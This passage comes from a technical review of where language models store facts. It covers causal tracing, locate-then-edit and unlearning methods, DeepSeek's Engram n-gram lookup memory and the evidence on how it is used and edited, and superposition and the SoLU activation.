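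Hase and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They still see value in causal tracing, which helped establish that the subject's last token is a good place to edit. That broad guidance has held up well. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found the same early-to-middle feed-forward site in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Edits at the subject's last token worked best in these models too. The best layers to edit overlapped with the layers that tracing identified but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring how well edits worked.

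Inferring a location from a successful edit is no safer than the reverse. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied 16 attention heads that a probe had linked to truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. A simple intervention on these heads steered the model towards truthful answers much better than one on random heads did. But when they optimised the intervention for each set of heads, random sets often worked just as well. They also tried 24 single heads, and five of them worked as well as fine-tuning across all the heads.

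### Finer locations and better edits

Tracing can also give different locations for what looks like one fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Some newer results are more favourable. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that take speech as input, edits work better at layers and words with larger average tracing effects. This supports using tracing to find a general region, as Meng and colleagues did, but doesn't show that tracing works for individual facts. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that adding a localisation step to an existing editor improved the editor's scores in all six combinations of model and benchmark, so other ways of locating information may help more than causal tracing.

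How much tracing helps also depends on which layers would otherwise be edited. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the traced layers with editing the last three. Success on the edited question was almost the same, at 95.2 per cent for the traced layers and 94.8 per cent for the last three. Editing the traced layers scored higher on a finer-grained test of generalisation, at 75.0 against 70.9, but was slightly worse at preserving fine-grained unrelated knowledge.

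An edited fact doesn't behave like one the model learned in training, even when the edit is made at a well-chosen layer. After a ROME edit, the new answer was 98 percentage points more probable than the true one on the edited prompt, but only 63 points more probable on paraphrases. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so editing a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's famous landmark. Multi-step questions, such as which country the Space Needle is in after that edit, are harder still. Zhong and colleagues introduced MQuAKE, a benchmark of such questions, in 2023 and found that edited models could usually state the new fact but often failed to answer questions that depended on it.

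Editing can also fail when many edits are made one after another. MEMIT, ROME's successor, spreads an edit over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit further restricts the update so that it leaves a sample of existing knowledge unchanged. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applied up to 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. When the edits were made sequentially, both methods failed after 2,000, and the model also lost general language ability. Editing all the facts in one batch still worked at 10,000.

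Liu and colleagues trace the difference to how the updates add up. For a batch, MEMIT finds the weight change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1\lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_{\mathrm{new}}-V_{\mathrm{new}}\rVert_F^2+\lambda_2\lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_0-V_0\rVert_F^2.$$

The first term fits the new facts, and the second preserves a sample of old ones. When the method is applied one edit at a time, it has no term for earlier edits, and the upper bound on the accumulated change grows linearly with their number. Knowing more accurately where facts are stored would not have fixed this. Methods that account for earlier keys, such as AlphaEdit, reduce the bound's growth to logarithmic. Liu and colleagues derived an update that keeps running totals and matches the batch solution after every edit, apart from rounding errors.

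### Removing knowledge from a known place

All these experiments share the weakness that nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They taught two models facts about fictitious authors by updating only a random 10 per cent of the feed-forward value vectors. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those vectors or another random 10 per cent. Across four unlearning methods, changing the right vectors was not significantly better at removing the facts while preserving other knowledge (all p-values were above 0.3).

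Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, used a similar idea and reached a more positive conclusion. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented personal data, restricting training on each group of profiles to its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then scored unlearning methods on how well their changes targeted the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it suppressed the data well. A method given the true locations scored 0.915.

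The difference showed up when they fine-tuned the models on other people's data and asked again for the deleted email addresses. The method given the true locations leaked the fewest addresses, though the best existing method was equally resistant for phone and driver's licence numbers. This suggests that location matters more for erasing information durably than for changing what a model says, which would explain why Lee, Hwang and colleagues saw no benefit. But the method given the true locations also used a different training objective from its rivals, so this comparison isolates the effect of location less cleanly than their random region did. Location also affected robustness in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025), where edits held up better when they targeted the layers that look up a fact instead of the components that later extract it.

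### A dedicated place for facts

The tracing results give designers a reason to try a memory in the early or middle layers, where it can act on a name the model has just read. They don't identify the best layer, which designers have to find by training models with the memory in different places. The locations found in a finished model can also change with further training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found that the components responsible for a task shifted during fine-tuning, although feed-forward components shifted much less than attention components.

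When a model has a memory module, its other layers can still learn the same facts, so editing an entry in the module might leave a second copy in the ordinary weights. Designs with built-in memory, such as Engram with its editing method EngramEdit, therefore need evidence that the model relies on the memory for the facts being edited. One test is to disable the module and check whether those facts disappear while other facts remain. Another is to delete an entry, fine-tune the model on unrelated facts and see whether the old answer returns.

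To guarantee that facts stay in one place, the designer has to control what training may change. Boglioni and colleagues recommend confining memorisation to particular parameters or modules when the data is sensitive. Their models trained this way scored only slightly lower on four general benchmarks than models trained without restrictions. But they knew in advance which documents contained the personal data. Ordinary training text mixes facts with grammar, style and reasoning, often within one sentence, so a designer who wants all facts in one module first needs a way to separate the facts from the rest.

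## Engram, a lookup memory for short word sequences

Engram, a memory module from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stores vectors in a large table and uses the last two or three tokens to determine which ones the model reads. This provides a simple rule for separating facts from the rest of what a model learns. Training can put anything that depends only on those tokens into the table, and the other parts of the network have to handle everything else.

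*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Engram with the argument that transformers waste layers on phrases that could be looked up in a table. Predicting text partly requires reasoning, which takes many layers and depends on the context. But much of any text consists of names and stock phrases that hardly vary. A transformer has no operation for looking these up, so its early layers have to rebuild them with attention and feed-forward steps every time they occur. If a table supplied them, those layers could do more useful work.

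The main evidence for this premise is an example that Cheng and colleagues take from a 2024 paper by Ghandeharioun and colleagues. Ghandeharioun's team took the vector at "Wales", the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", from each of the first six layers of a language model. They inserted each vector into a separate prompt that made a model describe it in words.

| Layer | Description of the vector at "Wales" |
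|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961–1997) |

The model seems to assemble the name step by step. But this is one name in one model, and the descriptions don't show that the six layers did nothing else. Engram's table also wouldn't replace all of these steps. A three-token lookup at "Wales" covers "Princess of Wales", so it could supply the title, but "Diana" is too far back, so another part of the model has to add it.

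### How the lookup works

An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, which shrinks DeepSeek's vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens by 23 per cent. At each position it then takes the 2-gram and the 3-gram that end there. The remaining 99,000 or so tokens allow almost 10 billion pairs and about $10^{15}$ triples, far too many for each to have its own row. Engram therefore uses a *hash function*, a fixed formula that turns any n-gram into a row number, and many n-grams share each row:

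$$z_{t,n,k} = \left(\bigoplus_{i=0}^{n-1} b_i\,x'_{t-i}\right) \bmod M_{n,k}.$$

Here $x'_{t-i}$ is the number of the token $i$ places back, the $b_i$ are fixed constants, and $M_{n,k}$ is the number of rows in the $k$-th table for n-grams of length $n$. The symbol $\oplus$ is XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

Suppose "Wales", "of" and "Princess" have the numbers 6, 3 and 5, and the constants are 7, 11 and 13. The products are 42, 33 and 65, and XOR combines them into 74. Dividing 74 by 23 leaves a remainder of 5, so the model reads row 5 of a table with 23 rows. In a second table with 29 rows, it reads row 16. For another phrase whose products combine into 28, the model would also read row 5 of the first table, but row 28 of the second. Using several tables of different sizes therefore makes it very unlikely that two phrases share the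 same row in every table.

Engram-27B, the main test model, has eight tables for each n-gram length. It reads one row of 80 numbers from each table and joins the 16 rows into a memory vector $e_t$ of 1,280 numbers.

The row numbers depend on how the tokeniser splits words. Lim and Chieu (2026), in *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module*, give the example of "Genghis", which one tokeniser splits into "Gen", "gh" and "is" and another into "G", "eng" and "his". A table trained with the first is useless to a model that uses the second. They instead computed the hash from the underlying bytes and let n-grams of all lengths share the same rows. In small models, with one run per variant, their version performed about as well as the original.

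The retrieved vector is the same in every context, so it can be wrong for a particular one. A phrase may have two meanings, or training may have shaped a row mainly for some other phrase that shares it. Engram deals with this through a gate:

$$k_t = W_K e_t, \qquad v_t = W_V e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t)\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(k_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

$W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, $h_t$ is the residual stream at position $t$, and $d$ is its width. RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size. The module adds $\alpha_t v_t$ and the output of a short convolution over the gated vectors to the stream.

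This gate is very sensitive. Without RMSNorm's learned scales, both rescaled vectors have length $\sqrt{d}$, so the number inside the sigmoid is $\sqrt{d}$ times the cosine of the angle between them. In Engram-27B, $d$ is 2,560, so a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93. A cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07, which means that slight disagreement between the memory and the context almost entirely suppresses a row.

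A computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the layer uses them, because the row numbers depend only on the tokens. When Cheng and colleagues added a table of 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion and kept the table off the graphics processor, the model ran only 2.8 per cent more slowly. That is a strong practical reason to use such a table, whether or not it frees the early layers for other computation.

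### Evidence that the module helps

The best evidence comes from matched comparisons with ordinary mixture-of-experts models, which leave most of their parameters idle on any given token. Cheng and colleagues kept the total parameter count and the computation per token fixed, and varied the split of idle parameters between the table and the experts.

In the larger of the two settings, the models had 9.9 billion parameters, of which 993 million were active for each token. The loss was 1.7248 nats with all the idle parameters in experts, and it fell to 1.7109 with about 20 per cent of them in the table. Moving more parameters to the table raised the loss again, and at about 60 per cent it was close to 1.7248. In the smaller setting, the best share for the table was also between 20 and 25 per cent. This U-shaped curve is good evidence that a table and experts do partly different work, because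 if either were simply better, the loss would be lowest with all the idle parameters in that one.

They then trained larger models on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. MoE-27B has 72 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. Engram-27B has 55 and uses the saved parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter memory, which it reads at layers 2 and 15 of 30. Engram-40B is larger than the other two because its memory has 18.5 billion parameters.

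| Test | MoE-27B | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (nats) | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| PopQA (little-known people and works) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
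| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

Engram-27B beat MoE-27B on every benchmark in the comparison, including about 20 not shown here, though sometimes by a small margin. The two models have the same number of parameters and use the same amount of computation, so this is solid evidence that Engram helps at that size.

Other positive results are less informative because the memory increased the total number of parameters. *Tensorizing Engram* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) added Engram to small GPT-style models. Training loss fell from 2.209 to 2.142 with 9 layers and from 1.792 to 1.771 with 18, but Engram added 26 million and 60 million parameters, respectively. Some of the gain may come from the extra parameters.

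Enlarging the table lowers loss more reliably than it improves accuracy. Cheng and colleagues added up to 13 billion parameters of memory to a fixed model and found that loss fell steadily and linearly with the logarithm of the table's size. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports the same steady fall in loss with larger n-gram tables, but accuracy on downstream tests levelled off. With a fixed number of parameters, the design with the lowest loss was not the most accurate one, so a designer who looked only at loss would make the table too large.

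### Evidence for why it helps

The rationale for Engram is that a table is a good place to store fixed knowledge and that using one frees layers for reasoning. Scores rose by 5.0 points on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 1.9 on TriviaQA and only 0.2 on PopQA, which both test factual knowledge. This suggests that storage is not the main advantage, since we would expect it to help most with questions about facts, particularly rare ones.

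The table may still store facts. To make room for it, 17 experts were removed from each layer of Engram-27B, and those experts would have stored facts too. The result suggests that the table holds rare facts about as well as the experts it replaced, so moving them there brings little net gain. Engram-40B scored 1.8 points higher than Engram-27B on PopQA, as one would expect if its extra 12.8 billion parameters gave it more room for facts.

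The gain on BBH fits the second idea better. Cheng and colleagues see it as a sign that the table takes over rebuilding names and phrases, which leaves more depth for reasoning. But two other results fit this explanation less well. The largest gain, 7.5 points, was on CCPM, a test about lines of classical Chinese poetry, where a memory for fixed wording should help directly. WinoGrande, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to, rose by only 0.2 points.

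Easy access to neighbouring positions could also explain Engram's better reasoning. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers give each position only that access and store no phrases, but they also improved reasoning in synthetic tasks. An n-gram lookup provides the same access, since the row retrieved at "Wales" depends on the preceding words "Princess of". One could test this explanation by comparing models with and without the table when both already have Canon layers. If the table's gain on reasoning mostly disappeared, access to neighbours would be the better explanation.

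Cheng and colleagues offer three further kinds of evidence for the depth account. For the first, they took a 12-layer model with 3 billion parameters and inserted a single memory of 1.6 billion parameters at each layer in turn. Layer 2 was best, with a loss of 1.770 nats, compared with 1.808 without any memory. Layer 1 was worse, presumably because the gate needs context from at least one round of attention, and results also got worse as the module moved deeper than layer 2. Splitting the memory between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

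The depth account predicts that early placement should work best, and the sweep is consistent with this prediction. But almost any useful information helps more when added early, because more layers can then use it. The sweep is therefore a good guide to where to put the module, but only weak evidence about what the module replaces.

The second kind of evidence came from the logit lens, which reads next-token predictions from intermediate layers. In both Engram models, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final ones than in MoE-27B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these models finish composing features in earlier layers. A simpler explanation is that the table contains statistics about which token tends to follow a phrase. Adding those to the stream at layer 2 would immediately bring its predictions closer to the final ones, even if the later layers did nothing new.

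For the third, they compared the layers of Engram-27B and MoE-27B using CKA, which measures the overall similarity between two sets of activations. For each Engram layer, they found the five most similar MoE layers and took the weighted average of their positions. Layer 5 of Engram-27B corresponded to about layer 12 of MoE-27B, which they interpret as extra effective depth.

This procedure exaggerates the shift in the first two layers. If someone compared a model with itself, the five layers most similar to layer 1 would probably be layers 1 to 5, which average 3 rather than 1. This bias can't explain a shift from layer 5 to layer 12, so that shift is probably at least partly real. The choice of inputs matters more. The comparison used activations only at the last token of named entities, where a table of names can contribute most, so the result is weak evidence about depth at other tokens.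 CKA can also be high because two layers share a few directions with very large variance.

*Lngram* (2026) describes a related design that looks up learned codes instead of token sequences, and also concludes that lookup lets a network form deeper representations earlier. The paper shows gates opening on phrases such as "Alexander the Great", which is evidence about when the model uses its memory but doesn't establish that the layers this frees do anything else. A more direct test would add a lookup table to a model, remove several layers, and check whether it still matches the deeper model on tasks that require many successive steps.

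Engram's results on long texts are more impressive. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table also handles local patterns that attention would otherwise process, which leaves more attention for distant tokens. To rule out that Engram was just a better model overall, they took an earlier Engram-27B checkpoint with the same loss as the finished MoE-27B, and extended both to texts of about 32,000 tokens. Engram-27B scored 97.0 on retrieving several items from a long text, against 84.2 for MoE-27B, and 87.2 against 77.0 on tracking the values of variables. MoE-27B was slightly better at finding a single item, at 100 against 97.6. These results are strong evidence that the module changes long-context ability and not only average loss. One could test whether attention heads really shift from local to distant tokens by measuring their attention weights directly.

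### The tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

Two large open models now use n-gram memories. One is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram tables, according to its 2026 technical report. The tables also cover 4-grams. DeepSeek left out the short convolution because the gain did not justify the added complexity. It placed the two Engram modules at the second and fifteenth of 40 layers to balance memory use during training, so the placement depended at least as much on engineering as on any theory of what early layers do.

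Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters plus 51 billion in n-gram tables, which it reads once, at layer 2. The Qwen team says the tables add capacity with almost no added computation or delay. That reason would hold even if the explanation about depth were wrong.

In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much these finished models depend on their lookup tables by setting every row to zero. The table below shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

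| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | −36.8 | −12.9 |
| TriviaQA | −14.4 | −9.7 |
| NQ-open (questions from web searches) | −9.3 | −5.2 |
| CMMLU (broad knowledge, in Chinese) | −8.1 | −4.5 |

With its Engram table zeroed, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 36.8 points on PopQA, about 70 per cent of its score. Its answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. Zeroing, like any ablation, measures how much the trained model relies on the table. It doesn't measure how much the table improved the model, because a model trained without one might have stored most of those facts in its other layers.

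Switching off Engram-27B's memory lowers its TriviaQA score far more than training with the memory raised it. When Cheng and colleagues switched the memory off, the model kept only 29 per cent of its score, which implies a fall of about 36 points, from 50.7 to about 15. MoE-27B, which never had a memory, scored 48.8, only 1.9 points below the intact Engram-27B.

Switching off a memory can still show what kind of information it stores. In the same test, Engram-27B retained 81 to 93 per cent of its scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. Factual recall therefore depends on the memory far more than reading comprehension does. However, Cheng and colleagues warn that switching off the memory puts the model in a state that didn't occur in training, which can cause unrelated failures, particularly on complex tasks.

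In their original paper, Cheng and colleagues showed the gates of Engram-27B opening on names such as "the Milky Way" and on stock phrases such as "By the way". Engram-27B has two Engram modules and splits its residual stream into four branches, so it computes eight gates for each token. Some of these gates showed no interpretable pattern, and the researchers displayed those that best matched the completion of a phrase, so the pictures establish that some gates behave as intended, but not that most do.

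In the two deployed models, Chen and colleagues found that gates tend to be large on rare names and small on common phrases. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?". At "The", the model read rows that had come up about half a million times in a sample of 115 million tokens, and the gate was 0.035. On the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", whose rows had come up at most 15 times, the gate was between 0.20 and 0.26. When they stored the table at very low precision, the model answered Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess.

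They also estimated how much each lookup contributes, using its gate value and the size of the retrieved row. Over 4,000 PopQA questions, rows that had appeared more than 1,000 times in the sample made up 32 per cent of the 2-gram lookups at the first module but only 3.8 per cent of the total contribution. Rows that never appeared in the sample made up 14 per cent of the lookups and 23 per cent of the contribution. PopQA's many obscure names exaggerate the contrast, but gate values were also negatively correlated with row frequency in ordinary English, Chinese and code, with correlations ranging from −0.02, which is close to zero, to −0.63.

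This agrees with only half of the original account. Names matter, as Cheng and colleagues said, but frequent stock phrases contribute little. If the table saved depth mainly by handling very common phrases, we would expect those phrases to contribute a lot. The deployed tables look more like a store of rare facts, a role that brought Engram-27B almost no gain on PopQA.

Size may explain the difference. The table in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is about 34 times as large as the one in Engram-27B, so it can hold far more obscure names. The amount of training may matter too. Chen and colleagues point to a small model, trained on only 82 million tokens, whose gate favoured frequent n-grams but did so less as training went on. If both explanations are right, an n-gram memory helps mainly with common phrases at first and stores more knowledge about obscure names as the table grows and training continues.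 Showing that this knowledge improves a model the size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would require training a model of that size without the memory.

The gates also respond to context, as their designers intended, so a frequent phrase can matter in one sentence and not in another. Chen and colleagues measured how open the gates were by summing their squares. In the second module, this sum for "a good" was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

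### A model that stopped using its memory

The clearest counterexample is Metis-1.6, a pair of models that Giulianno Vollmer built alone. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, October 2026) reported that both models had learned not to use their n-gram memories. The larger model, Logos, has 10.2 billion parameters and had another 1.77 billion in its memory. The smaller, Praxis, has 2.9 billion and had a memory of 0.6 billion. Vollmer trained both on 805 billion tokens before extending them to longer texts and fine-tuning them.

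By the end of the long-text stage, the average gate in Logos was between 0.0001 and 0.0031 at every place where the memory entered the stream. Deleting the memory from the released version lowered its loss on a sample of text by 0.0006 nats. In Praxis, deleting the memory lowered the loss by 0.0016 nats. Vollmer released both models without the memory.

Measuring reliance on the table is more informative here than in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because the absence of any drop after deletion shows that the finished model gets nothing from its table. A large drop, by contrast, wouldn't show that a model had gained from having one. The table could still have helped earlier in training, but the gates are so small that there is no particular reason to think so.

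Vollmer gives two reasons for the result. First, the memory came after two Mamba-2 layers, recurrent layers with a convolution over four tokens. These convolutions may already have combined neighbouring tokens, leaving the table with nothing to add. Second, each table had only about 1.7 million rows, so frequent and rare n-grams shared rows and the retrieved vectors were noisy.

Both explanations are plausible, but results from other models make them less convincing. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has a recurrent layer with short convolutions before its memory, yet it loses 12.9 PopQA points without the table. Convolutions can build a vector for the phrase "Princess of Wales", but they have very few parameters to store who held the title. As for noise, Engram-27B came to depend heavily on its tables, though each had about 2.3 million rows, which isn't many more.

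The gate itself differs in a way that may matter more. In Metis-1.6, it has the form

$$g_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h_t \cdot v}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right),$$

where $v$ and $b$ are learned and stay the same for every phrase. (Each branch of the stream has its own pair, at each injection site and on each of the model's two passes.) Nothing in this formula depends on the retrieved row. Engram's gate compares the row with the context and can reject one bad row while letting through the next. The Metis gate can respond only to the context, so if many rows are noisy, the easiest way for training to reduce the damage is to lower $b$ and close the gate everywhere. In DeepSeek's own tests, context-aware gating was one of the three components whose removal raised the loss most.

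A faulty set-up also limits what one can conclude. Vollmer had chosen AdaMuon as the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, but the training code never read that setting and ran a mixture of Muon and AdamW instead. Vollmer had meant the attention matrices to use Muon, but because of a mismatch in names, they all used AdamW for the whole of pretraining. The learning rates were also untuned. The memory tables had a separate optimiser, so the fault didn't affect them directly, though it could have changed how the surrounding layers learned to use them.

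Vollmer therefore treats all the architectural conclusions as conditional on this optimiser, and plans a 50-billion-parameter table for the next version. Metis-1.6 shows that a model won't necessarily learn to use an n-gram memory added to it, but not why. Finding the cause would require changing the convolutions, the table size, the gate and the optimiser one at a time.

### Editing facts in the table

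If a model stores facts in a table, they should be easier to correct than facts stored in ordinary weights. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the n-gram embeddings. This is difficult because the table's rows correspond to word sequences rather than facts. The same fact can be worded in many ways that activate different n-grams, and an n-gram can occur in sentences about many different facts.

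Their method has three steps:

1. The model writes several phrasings of the prompt, because the words just before the subject affect which n-grams it reads.
2. As in ROME, gradient descent searches for a change to the memory vector at the subject's last token that makes the model give the new answer. The same change has to work for all the phrasings.
3. The method distributes this change over the n-grams that the phrasings activate, by minimising

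$$\lVert AU-B\rVert_F^2+\sum_j \lambda_j\lVert u_j\rVert_2^2.$$

Each row of $A$ marks which n-grams one phrasing uses, and the matching row of $B$ is the change that phrasing needs. Row $u_j$ of $U$ is the update to n-gram $j$. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is higher for short and frequent n-grams, which many unrelated texts also use. Suppose an edit needs a change of size 1 at "Needle", where the model reads the 2-gram "Space Needle" with a penalty of 1 and the 3-gram "The Space Needle" with a penalty of 0.1. The best solution changes the 3-gram by 0.83 and the 2-gram by 0.08, so most of the edit goes into the more specific entry and the total falls slightly short of the target.

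Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits in sequence on CounterFact, a collection of false statements that Meng and colleagues also used. The table gives the success rate on the edited prompts, on new paraphrases and on unrelated facts that should not change.

| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit, which changes the experts | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
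| Fine-tuning the entries used at the subject | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Simple fine-tuning of the entries used at the subject protected unrelated facts as well as EngramEdit did, so restricting changes to those entries was enough. EngramEdit does better on paraphrases, mostly because it updates n-grams from several phrasings. The edit can still fail when someone uses a different wording. About 2 per cent of the new paraphrases activated none of the entries updated for the fact, and these accounted for half of the failures.

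Results on other tests are good but more mixed. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, EngramEdit succeeded on 97.3 per cent of edited prompts and 93.7 per cent of paraphrases, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 41.6 to 38.3 per cent. On MQuAKE, the benchmark of multi-step questions, EngramEdit was no better than ordinary fine-tuning when the model had to answer immediately, but nearly three times as accurate as the best alternative when the model wrote out its reasoning. Writing an intermediate answer puts the relevant name into the text, and the name then activates the edited entries. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general language tasks, with the largest loss on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

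All of these experiments used one model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has n-gram embeddings but not DeepSeek's Engram module. Cai and colleagues derive their method for memories that add the retrieved embeddings together, and extend the mathematics to gated memories. In a gated memory, editing a row also changes its key, which changes the gate, and a gate close to zero would block most of the new content. It is therefore unclear whether the high scores carry over to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

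The experiments also don't establish that the model stored the old fact only in the table. When Cai and colleagues switched off the updates for an edited fact, the model favoured the original answer again, which confirms that the edits work through the table. But switching them off also restored the original embeddings, so the old answer could have come from those embeddings, the ordinary weights or both. Setting those embeddings to zero instead would help show which. The distinction matters most to anyone who wants to delete private information, not just correct an outdated fact.

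## Superposition and architectures meant to prevent it

Engram gives one kind of information its own place in the model and leaves the rest of the network mostly unchanged. A more ambitious aim is to give every feature its own place, ideally a single neuron, so that people could interpret the network one neuron at a time. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce this, and the usual explanation is superposition. Anthropic's SoLU activation function and OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are both meant to discourage features from sharing neurons. In late 2026, several researchers argued that there was much less superposition than the field had assumed.

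### Why features would share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used a very small network to show when sharing pays. The network compresses $n$ features into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then reconstructs them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2\Big].$$

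The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of the squared errors, with the error in feature $i$ weighted by $I_i$. In the artificial data, each feature is zero with probability $S$, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

A network with a single dimension for two equally important features can store only the first and always output the average value for the second. Or it can store the two in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then $h$ is 0.8 and the reconstruction is 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If both are active, at 0.8 and 0.5, then $h$ is 0.3 and the reconstruction is 0.3 and 0, so both values are wrong.

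Each feature is active with probability $p = 1 - S$. The average loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$ if the model drops the second feature and $p^2/3$ if the two features share a dimension.

| How often each feature is active | Loss from dropping one | Loss from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% of the time | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% of the time | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

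Sharing is better when $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Its advantage keeps growing as $p$ falls further, because sharing does damage only when both features are active at once, and the chance of that shrinks as $p^2$.

Elhage and colleagues found the same progression with five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. In a pentagon of vectors of length 1, a feature with a value of 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones, but it also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69, and longer vectors only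 partly correct this.

A model can therefore benefit from having features share dimensions when the features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions. The toy model doesn't establish whether, or where, language models do this. Its hidden vector $h$ has no activation function, which makes it more like the residual stream than like a layer of neurons. In a further experiment, a network had to compute absolute values using ReLU neurons, and single neurons again represented several features once the features were sparse enough. This second network is a closer analogy for feed-forward layers, though it is still a toy model.

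Polysemanticity is also easy to mistake for superposition. A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, and superposition is a proposed cause of this. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features lie along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features because the features aren't aligned with individual neurons. But there is no superposition, since there are no more features than neurons and the features don't interfere. An architecture that fixed the alignment would make these neurons readable without reducing the layer's capacity, whereas removing superposition means storing fewer features or adding neurons.

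### SoLU

Anthropic had tried an architectural remedy a few months before it published the toy model. *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), also led by Elhage, changed the activation function in the feed-forward layers. The usual functions treat each neuron separately. SoLU makes the neurons of a layer compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

SoLU multiplies each entry of its input by that entry's softmax weight, so it shrinks a feature spread over many neurons much more than a feature that occupies one. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length. SoLU turns the first into roughly (3.8, 0, 0, 0), because softmax gives the large entry 95 per cent of the weight, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its former size. This creates pressure during training for each feature to have its own neuron.

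To measure the effect, the researchers looked at the texts that activated each neuron most, without knowing which model it came from, and judged whether they could quickly find a clear hypothesis about the neuron. The share of neurons that passed rose from 35 per cent with the ordinary activation function to 60 per cent with SoLU, although the improvement was smaller in the largest models.

With SoLU alone, models performed only about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. This loss would be expected if the ordinary models had been using superposition and SoLU had removed some of it. The researchers then added a normalisation step after SoLU to rescale the layer's activations to a standard size. This restored performance to about the level of an ordinary transformer and kept most of the interpretability gain.

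The Anthropic team concluded that SoLU may have made some features easier to see by hiding others more deeply. When all the activations in a layer are small, the normalisation step scales them up again, so a feature spread thinly over many neurons can survive. The team could not settle whether SoLU had hidden features with their interpretability measure, because it relied on the strongest activations and the hidden features would be in the weak ones. The recovery in performance does not prove that superposition had come back, because normalisation may have made training work better, as the team hoped when they first added it.

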